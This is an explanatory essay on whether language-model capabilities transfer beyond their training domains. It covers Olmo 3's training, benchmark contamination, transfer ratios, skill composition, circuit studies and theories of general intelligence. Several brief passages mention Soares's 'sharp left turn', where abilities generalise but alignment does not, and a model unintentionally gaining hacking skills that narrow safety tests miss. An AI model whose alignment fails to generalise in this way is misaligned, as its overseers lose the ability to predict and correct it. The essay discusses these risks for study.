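# Do AI capabilities generalise far beyond their training domains?

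## What does it mean to perform well outside the training domains?

Generalisation is a system's ability to do well on inputs that its training did not include. For decades researchers measured it narrowly, by training a system on most of a collection of examples and testing it on the rest. A spam filter trained on a million emails, for example, would be tested on a few thousand more from the same inboxes. Generalisation is a wider question for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on text about almost everything, then train them intensively on a few kinds of task, mainly mathematics and programming. People also use the models for contracts, diagnoses and scientific research.

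Researchers disagree about how much skill transfers from one domain to another. A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as competition mathematics or contract law. Some researchers expect skill to transfer widely because they think a compact set of thinking abilities, a general core of intelligence, works almost anywhere. Others see a large stock of separate skills, each learned from data about that skill. A related dispute is whether abilities generalise further than alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Both disputes depend on what counts as "outside the training domains", and people use the phrase in several ways.

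### How developers train a language model

AI training happens in stages. Most developers keep their training data private, so the best public record comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage and release the data for each.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next slightly more probable, and repeats this trillions of times. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help with prediction, so the model acquires some of each. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and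 most of the rest came from academic papers and computer code. The Olmo 3 team then added a shorter phase, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Some of this material was very similar to known tests. For each of the 7,500 practice problems that accompany MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the team generated 100 similar ones.

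All training after this is post-training, which shapes how the model answers and acts. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses by predicting them with the same next-token objective as before (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million such pairs, about 72% of them from mathematics, science and coding.

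In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model needs no example answers to copy. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests. Training then subtracts the average score for the task's attempts from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts for +0.75 and a failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained this way on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following and general chat, although another language model graded the chat responses.

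### Three senses of "not trained for"

A domain can be absent from the pretraining data, as a programming language invented after the data was collected would be. It can be present in pretraining but absent from post-training. Or it can be present in the data without being a target, meaning that nobody collected examples to make the model good at it or tuned the training to raise the model's score on it.

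Contract law is a trained domain for Olmo 3 if pretraining counts, but very nearly an untrained one if only post-training does. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned, 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl by topic and separately by format. Crime and law made up 3.1% of it by topic. Legal notices, the format that covers terms of service and licence agreements, made up 0.6%, or about 1.2 billion tokens, which is roughly the length of nine thousand novels. Any model pretrained on this kind of data has processed a great many contracts. Yet neither Olmo 3's fine-tuning data nor its reinforcement learning data has a category for law, although a set of about 7,000 college examination questions in the latter may include some law questions.

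It is harder to say whether law was a target. The team tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law, and turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions partly because this raised such scores. In that sense the team was aiming at law, but only as one subject among many.

Which sense of "outside the training domains" matters depends on the claim. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats law as an unseen domain for a model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. That is the right choice for studying what reinforcement learning adds, but it wouldn't support an argument that the model can reason about law from first principles, because the model has already been trained on nine thousand novels' worth of contracts. A developer worried about unplanned skills should care most about skills that training never targeted,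 whether or not the training data included relevant text.

### Shift, transfer and elicitation

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For language models, the language, subject or task may differ, or the world may have changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that once signalled a bad review and later became slang for something good. According to the survey, broad training gives language models some resilience to mild shifts, but a severe shift, such as a move into highly specialised jargon, can cause an abrupt drop in performance. A claim that a model "generalises" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the shift was.

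Transfer is improvement in one domain that results from training in another. It is near when the two domains closely resemble each other and far when they share little on the surface. If practising algebra improves a model's geometry, that is near transfer, while an improvement in how it reads an indemnity clause would be far transfer. Many pairs of domains fall in between. Mathematics and programming, for example, look different on the page, but both proceed by exact steps to an answer that is right or wrong.

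However, a higher score after training can also come from elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had. For example, a model might solve a certain legal puzzle once in twenty attempts and, after training on mathematics, solve it half the time. It may have learned something about legal reasoning, or it may have learned only to write out its steps before answering, which lets it use abilities it gained in pretraining. The second explanation is a serious possibility because, under the credit rule described above, reinforcement learning gets no signal from a task the model never solves.

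To test whether later training created an ability or only made it more reliable, researchers give the earlier model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the earlier model already produced the right answers in some attempts, later training only made them more frequent. Ettinger and colleagues wanted their own pretrained model to be a base from which post-training could easily elicit thinking and tool use. They also report that one post-training step, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised pass@k on competition mathematics, and they interpret this as a real extension of what the model can do. Pass@k is less informative when a question has few possible answers, because a model can succeed by guessing. Random guesses at a question with four options will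 include the right one at least once in twenty attempts 99.7% of the time.

### Why "outside training" is hard to establish

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can make recall look like reasoning. Developers filter for it, usually by searching the training data for strings of characters or words that also occur in the test. This method misses reworded questions.

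In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much standard filters miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training items that share a test question's underlying logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They used numerical representations of meaning to find the training items closest to each test question, and a language model judged whether they matched. Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. For example, one exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different code. Of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, 76% had at least one semantic duplicate.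 The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

Training on these duplicates also raises scores on questions that have no duplicates. The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed flat on a separate test of detective stories. When duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the team's estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unduplicated questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The flat score on the detective stories is weak evidence that the MuSR gains did not reflect better reasoning in general. Olmo 3 scored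 28% on that test, against about 24% for random guessing, and a test that hard could hide a modest improvement. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in a 1% sample of the pretraining data, which suggests that contamination is not universal, although a sample that small cannot rule duplicates out.

Contamination also complicates the question of elicitation. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases in which midtraining data already contained the test, and rewards unrelated to correctness then raised scores as much as rewards for correct answers did.

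Researchers could discover this because Olmo 3's training data is public. Outsiders cannot run the same search for most leading models, and the web is so varied that *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar input as blurry. One alternative is to train a small model from scratch on fully controlled data. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a model only on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on misspelled words, which were therefore almost certainly new to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports experiments on models trained from scratch for the same reason. However, a small model's failure on unfamiliar input may be weak evidence about a model with vastly more training. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody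 has yet tried to strictly separate training and test data for a large language model and verify the separation on open data.

### A simple measure of transfer

The simplest way to put a number on transfer is to divide the gain on an untrained domain by the gain on the trained one. Suppose that a model practises mathematics and its mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, while its law score rises from 50 to 54:

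transfer ratio = (54 − 50) / (60 − 40) = 4 / 20 = 0.2

A ratio of 1 would mean that law gained as many points as mathematics, and a ratio of 0 that it gained none. A negative ratio would mean that training on mathematics made the model worse at law. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a version that first divides each gain by the starting score. By that measure, law improves by 8% and mathematics by 50%, so the ratio falls to 0.16. Neither version is the correct one, so ratios from different studies can't be compared directly.

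A small gain in the trained domain can make the ratio misleading. One model in Huan and colleagues' study improved its average mathematics score only from 27.7 to 32.3, and its ratio for other kinds of reasoning was 7.4. Nearly all of that came from a single planning benchmark, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Its scores fell on two of the other three benchmarks in the group, and without the planning benchmark the same formula gives about −0.25. A gain that large after training on mathematics alone looks more like elicitation of an existing ability than a new ability to plan. Perhaps the original model could not put its answers in the expected form.

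Test scores also vary between runs. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If scores on the law test in the example varied as much, the difference between two scores would be uncertain by about 2 points, and the ratio of 0.2 could easily be 0.1 or 0.3.

The ratio also doesn't account for the starting level. A model that scored 95 in law before it practised any mathematics has almost no room to improve in law, so its ratio will be close to zero, however broad its abilities. The ratio measures the effect of one stage of training and excludes whatever carried over during pretraining, which may be most of the transfer.

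### What turns on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress depend on how far capabilities transfer beyond the training domains. About four fifths of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts were in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, where a fixed program can check the result. Much paid work has no such checker. If capabilities transfer widely, rising scores in programming are a fair guide to what models will soon do in law or management. Otherwise, each profession needs its own data and grading methods, and progress there will be slower and more uneven.

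How far capabilities generalise also affects how much control a developer has over which dangerous skills a model has. If models gained only the abilities they were deliberately trained in, a company could leave certain subjects out of training and would know which dangerous skills to test for. But if abilities transfer widely, a model trained to repair software might unintentionally become good at breaking into it, and a safety test limited to the intended skills would miss this.

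About 90,000 of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, or about 4%, deal with safety, and the behaviour they teach has to hold in situations unlike any of them. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects it won't. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

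## Why would learning in one domain help in another?

Practice in one domain can help in another only if the two have something in common and the learner picks it up. Even within a single domain, learning fails if the problems have nothing in common.

### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learning method is 50% accurate on examples it has not seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) sets out several "no free lunch" theorems, including this one, and disputes their use as a guide to practice.

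A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a bank describes loan applicants by three yes-or-no facts: whether they have a job, own a home and have borrowed before. That makes eight kinds of applicant. The bank has repayment records for six kinds and wants to predict the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways: both repay, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Whatever the bank predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of these cases, one kind in two cases, and neither in one case.

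average correct = (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1 out of 2, or 50%

A large neural network does no better here than a coin. Neither does a rule that reverses whatever pattern the six records show.

The calculation treats all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds as equally likely. If they were, knowing six labels would not help predict the other two, and a course in mathematics would provide no information about contract law.

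### Simple patterns

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. By this measure, almost all possible data is noise, since at most about one bit string in a million has a program 21 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far better than that. When they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, they could rule out random labels with extremely high confidence.

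In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to build this expectation into a learner. His prior, the set of probabilities a learner starts with, gives each explanation a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. Suppose that in the bank's six records, the applicants with jobs repaid and the others didn't. The shortest explanation is that people with jobs repay. An explanation with an exception for one of the missing kinds needs three more bits to specify which of the eight kinds it is, so its weight is an eighth as large. The weights are therefore 1 for no exceptions, 1/8 for an exception for either missing kind alone, and 1/64 for exceptions for both. This makes the chance that a missing kind follows the job rule 8/9, or 89%. The improvement over 50% comes entirely from the assumption that short explanations are more often true, and in a world full of exceptions the same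 prior would predict less accurately than a coin flip.

Neural networks have a similar bias without anyone adding it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), researchers randomly set the internal numbers of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and checked which function it computed. The network could express almost all of the roughly 10^38 possible functions, yet the ones that came up often were all simple. Goldblum and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions showed a stronger bias. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random internal numbers, produced simple sequences more often than chance would. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes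 settings in which the bias breaks down, though developers don't typically use them.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs to classify the images. The network did well, even though neighbouring pixels had no connection with each other. The researchers trained it on each kind of table it had to classify, so the experiment is good evidence that one kind of learner can master many domains, but no evidence that learning about airline delays helps with anything else. Learning in one domain helps in another only if the two share rules, so that a single program covering both is shorter than two separate ones.

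### A limit on error in a new domain

There is a mathematical limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from the domain it was trained on (the source) to another (the target). Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

A program that learned to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable might then have to sort reviews of kitchen appliances. The joint error is the smallest total error, on film reviews plus appliance reviews, that any single classifier of the same type could achieve. The divergence measures how different the two sets of reviews are, based on how often two classifiers of that type disagree on each set. It is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of such classifiers, between the rate of disagreement on film reviews and the rate on appliance reviews.

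If the source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.30 and the joint error is 0.01, the target error is at most 0.33. To see why, suppose that the best joint classifier misclassifies 0.5% of the reviews in each domain. The trained classifier misclassifies 2% of film reviews, so the two can disagree on at most 2.5% of them. Because half the divergence is 0.30, they can disagree on at most 30 percentage points more of the appliance reviews, or 32.5%. The trained classifier can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint classifier or where the joint classifier is also wrong, so its error on appliance reviews is at most 32.5% + 0.5% = 33%.

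The true error could still be 1%, because the bound covers the worst case. The two classifiers that produce the largest gap may be unrelated to the one in use. If half the divergence were 0.90, the bound would be 0.93, which would be too loose to predict whether the classifier would succeed or fail.

For large language models the bound is looser still. A more flexible type of classifier gives more pairs to compare, so the divergence can only grow. A very flexible network could represent two classifiers that agree on every mathematics text and disagree on every contract, which pushes half the divergence close to 1. The joint error is more instructive than the divergence. For example, "unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a toaster. If most words changed their meaning like this, no word-based classifier could do well in both domains, and a low error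 on film reviews would not help predict the error on appliance reviews. However, measuring the joint error requires labelled examples from the target domain, which developers hoping for transfer tend to lack.

### Transfer through shared skills

Following a proof and reading a contract both require keeping track of what "it" refers to and working out what follows from an "if". A model that gets better at these skills on proofs should also get better at contracts. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical argument.

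Arora and Goyal start from an old example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A model that lacks any of these skills will tend to predict the surrounding text badly. Researchers have found that prediction improves steadily with scale. When the model and its training data both grow tenfold, the avoidable part of its prediction error falls by roughly half. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes of understanding fall at the same rate.

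They also assume that each passage draws its skills at random from a large set. If so, the remaining mistakes can't be concentrated in a large share of the skills, so most skills must improve. The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages and scaling it up by a factor of ten cuts this to 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, the larger model misunderstands something in at most 10% of the pairs, so it is at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller model was with single ones. Scaling up by another factor of ten gives the same competence with groups of four, and a third tenfold increase gives it with groups of eight.

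No training set could cover all these combinations. A thousand skills taken four at a time give

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 ≈ 41 billion combinations

In a talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora compared counts of this kind with a training set of about 10 trillion tokens. For groups of four from a thousand skills, a training set that size might cover every combination, since it has about 240 tokens for each one and a passage that uses ten skills contains 210 different groups of four. But real text repeats common combinations and leaves out most rare ones, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large for the training set to cover. Ten thousand skills taken eight at a time give about 2.5 × 10^27 combinations, so a model that can handle even a small fraction of them must be handling some that it never saw in training.

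The weakest assumption is that skills mix at random, because contracts and proofs each tend to combine particular skills. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or finance, that draw on the same skills, but they can't predict how fast a model improves within each cluster. Their guarantee also covers only text like the training data, so it explains how a model could combine familiar skills in new ways but doesn't show whether those skills still work in an unfamiliar kind of text.

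### Tests of skill combination

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction by asking models to illustrate several randomly chosen skills in a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic. One task was to write about sewing using a metaphor, a red herring and a simple logical deduction. Most models struggled to combine three skills. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did reasonably well with five, and the researchers estimated that at least a third of its correct answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training data.

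Smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then asked the model to combine other skills, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 37% after.

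The single-skill training texts included the supposedly held-out skills, so the model had trained on them separately. But after training on the single-skill texts alone, it succeeded with three skills only 5% of the time. The model mostly carried over something about combining skills, possibly a fairly modest trick such as how to fit several devices into two sentences. It still succeeded only 9% of the time with four skills and 2% with five.

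Experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that a model needs both separate skills and practice in combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combined them. Training on the combined tasks greatly improved performance on those tasks and mostly preserved or improved the separate skills. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers trained models only on chains of three functions, each applied to the result of the one before. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on new combinations of two to eight functions by an average of 40.3%, but it helped far less on combinations the models had already seen.

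A model needs the separate skills before it can learn to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two ways of training a small Llama model. Supervised fine-tuning directly on combined tasks gave 10.5% accuracy on a zero-shot test used to check for reliance on memorised patterns. Fine-tuning on the separate skills, followed by reinforcement learning on combined tasks, gave 36.9%.

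### A large store of narrow rules

A model could also do well in many domains with very little transfer, by storing a huge number of narrow rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this when they examined how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They looked for each model's arithmetic circuit, the set of internal components it uses to work out the answer. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different question, and measured how much the answer changed.

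About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, did most of the computation. A neuron is a single unit in the network that outputs one number. One of these neurons was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range slightly more probable. Others responded to different numerical patterns. The answer 158 fitted more of the active patterns than any other number, although no single neuron computed it. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. The match was approximate, since a neuron counted if its activity overlapped with a rule by more than 60%. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so even addition and subtraction shared only some of their important neurons. *Language Models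 Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports narrow rules in another basic task.

If domains share skills, training in one should improve performance in every other domain that uses the same skills, and damage to a shared part of the model should harm performance in all of them. This wouldn't imply that a general core of intelligence exists, because there could be thousands of shared parts, each useful in only a few domains. If a model is instead mostly a store of narrow rules, its performance on a problem should depend on how many similar examples it trained on, and rewording the problem without changing its substance could be enough to make the model fail.

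### What researchers find inside trained models

Language models often fail at arithmetic written in words even when they can do it in digits. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in both formats. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The models were of modest size and had no post-training, so these scores are weak evidence about today's leading systems. Models whose circuit for English problems overlapped more with their circuit for digits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.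 This fits the idea that skills transfer through shared parts, and shows that a model can easily fail to use a part it already has.

The parts of a model that different tasks share can consist of narrow rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons add the numbers for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They form clusters, each tracking one repeating feature of the total, such as its last digit or whether it is odd or even. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February".

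The model had this part but still lacked some abilities that depend on it. When it answered a question about months wrongly, copying its internal state into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total 63% of the time, so it had often done the addition but failed to convert the total into a month. Surprisingly, it also couldn't do the same kind of calculation when the researchers posed it as explicit remainder arithmetic. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports another shared part, used for counting down.

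Addition questions are closely related to one another, however. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared much more distant tasks. It identified the most important 0.1% of neurons in six models for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting the important neurons for one task reduced accuracy on another by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

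Arithmetic, logic and computer code, all grouped under formal reasoning, shared many neurons. If transfer follows shared neurons, practice in mathematics should help a model with programming much more than with guessing how a colleague feels. This pattern is evidence against both a single core used for every task and a separate set of rules for each one.

How much sharing researchers find between tasks depends partly on the size of the components they examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of large components, some containing thousands of neurons, with circuits made of individual neurons. By one of its two methods, removing the large components that mattered for a task lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those that mattered for other tasks, so almost everything looks shared at that scale. Individual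 neurons were much more specific to a task, but they also varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. A store of narrow rules would produce roughly this pattern, with different sums triggering different rules.

Two tasks can use compatible calculations without using the same neurons. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handles tasks such as moving two days forward in the week or two notes up a musical scale. The median overlap between the neurons used for different tasks was only about 12%. The researchers disabled one task's neurons while the model worked on a second task, then filled in those neurons' activity from a run of the first task. This repaired much more of the damage when both tasks required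 the same step, such as moving two places forward. The study covers only seven closely related kinds of task, but it means that the 3% overlap between distant domains in Han and colleagues' study doesn't rule out transfer between them.

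## Is there a general core of intelligence?

The shared parts that researchers have found inside language models are small, such as the 28 neurons that Llama uses for several kinds of addition. A general core that works in almost any domain would be a far bigger discovery. Nobody has found one in a brain or a neural network, so the case for it depends on definitions, theoretical arguments and human psychology.

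### Performance in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down many informal definitions of intelligence to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

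Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description, in bits. Simpler environments get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits, and the longest was chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn everything at chess and nothing elsewhere, for a score of 2^(−20), or about 0.000001. A crude learner might just keep a table of which action paid off after each observation. If it earned half the reward in the two simple environments and none at chess, its score would be

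0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/32 ≈ 0.078

That is about 80,000 times Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter also rank a learner of this kind above Deep Blue. The learner still fails in some very simple environments, such as one that rewards the agent only for switching between two actions, because its table doesn't include its previous action. Extending the table to cover the last two steps solves this problem and many others, so one small addition raises the score in many environments.

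Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The preference for simplicity is also disputed. Legg and Hutter defend it with a typical IQ question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated formula fits these numbers and gives 58, but people consider 10 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small, but ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

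The formula puts no restriction on what is inside the agent, so a vast store of narrow rules could get a high score. But the agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, has a very short definition. It considers every program that fits its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI shows that a compact core is possible in principle, but it would need unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that such a core could run in a brain or a data centre.

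### A method for working things out

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a practical core exists. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that there is "a single bucket of answers" to questions such as what the environment is like, how to learn about it, and which actions will have a desired effect. A system with a false belief makes bad predictions, and training corrects the belief, so very different training processes should push systems towards the same methods. He believes a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists at all, instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions.

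The argument is more convincing for methods than for knowledge. The world has only one correct description, but it is extremely long, so someone who knows how to test a hypothesis still has to look up the boiling point of ethanol or the rules on breach of contract. Yudkowsky also doesn't describe the general core in enough detail for anyone to look for it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a more specific candidate for such a core in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He describes a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Evolution does this with genes, and scientists do it with theories. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

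Selection is the difficult part. A chess program can simulate games, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Nothing similar exists for running a business or planning a military campaign. There, people rely on both outside evidence and what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. People developed mathematics for centuries without proof assistants, and their discernment improved along the way. Because discernment can work in any domain, it would make the whole loop general.

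Byrnes himself raises the objection that discernment may achieve little without evidence, since fields with little hard evidence, such as moral philosophy and economics, have arguably made almost no progress in fifty years. He thinks the objection has some truth in it but is much too strong, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. If the objection is right, a general core of intelligence will be of limited use in domains where an AI has neither experiments nor an automatic checker.

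When Byrnes wrote, he thought public AI models didn't have the full loop to any significant degree. They could judge ideas, but what they worked out in a conversation didn't permanently change what they knew. He didn't rule out that newer models would soon acquire the loop.

### Efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, rather than how well it performs them. The definition accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised.

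If two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, but one needed a hundred games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it barely generalises. A language model's success at contract law may therefore be weak evidence of its intelligence, because it trained on so many contracts.

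*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence too narrowly. He measures it with abstract puzzles, and a high score might show only an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. This is a stronger objection to the test than to the definition.

A system can score high on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and low on Chollet's. For example, a company with enough data for every profession could build a system that performs well in all of them despite learning slowly. Its customers might not care, but the system would struggle wherever data is scarce, as it is at the frontier of a science.

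### Tools, services and culture

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a simple core in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. In his view, a mind is capable mainly because it contains many useful tools and facts, which accumulate slowly. Economic growth likewise comes mostly from many small innovations, few of which help every industry. "Intelligence" would then be a summary of many separate abilities, much as a country's output is the sum of what thousands of firms produce. Hanson's view fits the evidence of narrow rules inside language models, and it implies that an AI that improves at one thing will usually improve at only a few others.

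Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translation or circuit design. Some services would develop new ones, and together they could do almost any job without any one of them being a general agent. Today's chatbots fit this picture poorly in one respect, because a single network translates, writes code and discusses law. Drexler's account also requires something that can create a skill on demand, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Byrnes mean by a core, but he places this ability in a whole research and development process rather than in a single mind.

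Others credit culture. People today have much the same brains as the ancient Egyptians but know vastly more, because each generation learned from the one before. According to Byrnes, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on far more ideas. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope doesn't expect them to make a similar sudden leap. Byrnes replies that someone also has to reject the bad ideas and build on the rest, and that an AI that could do this by itself could go far beyond the culture it learned from.

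### Why scores on different tests correlate

Human psychology appears to offer direct evidence of a core, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how well 24 schoolchildren could distinguish small differences in light, weight and pitch. Three people separately rated the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between the sensory scores and the ratings were positive, averaging 0.38, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. In another group, sensory discrimination had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance in classics, French, English and mathematics.

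Spearman adjusted the first figure to about 0.58 to account for measurement error and other influences. He had to guess the size of many of the errors, and the groups were small. But later research confirmed the general pattern that scores on cognitive tests almost always correlate positively. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, summarises much of this correlation. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores.

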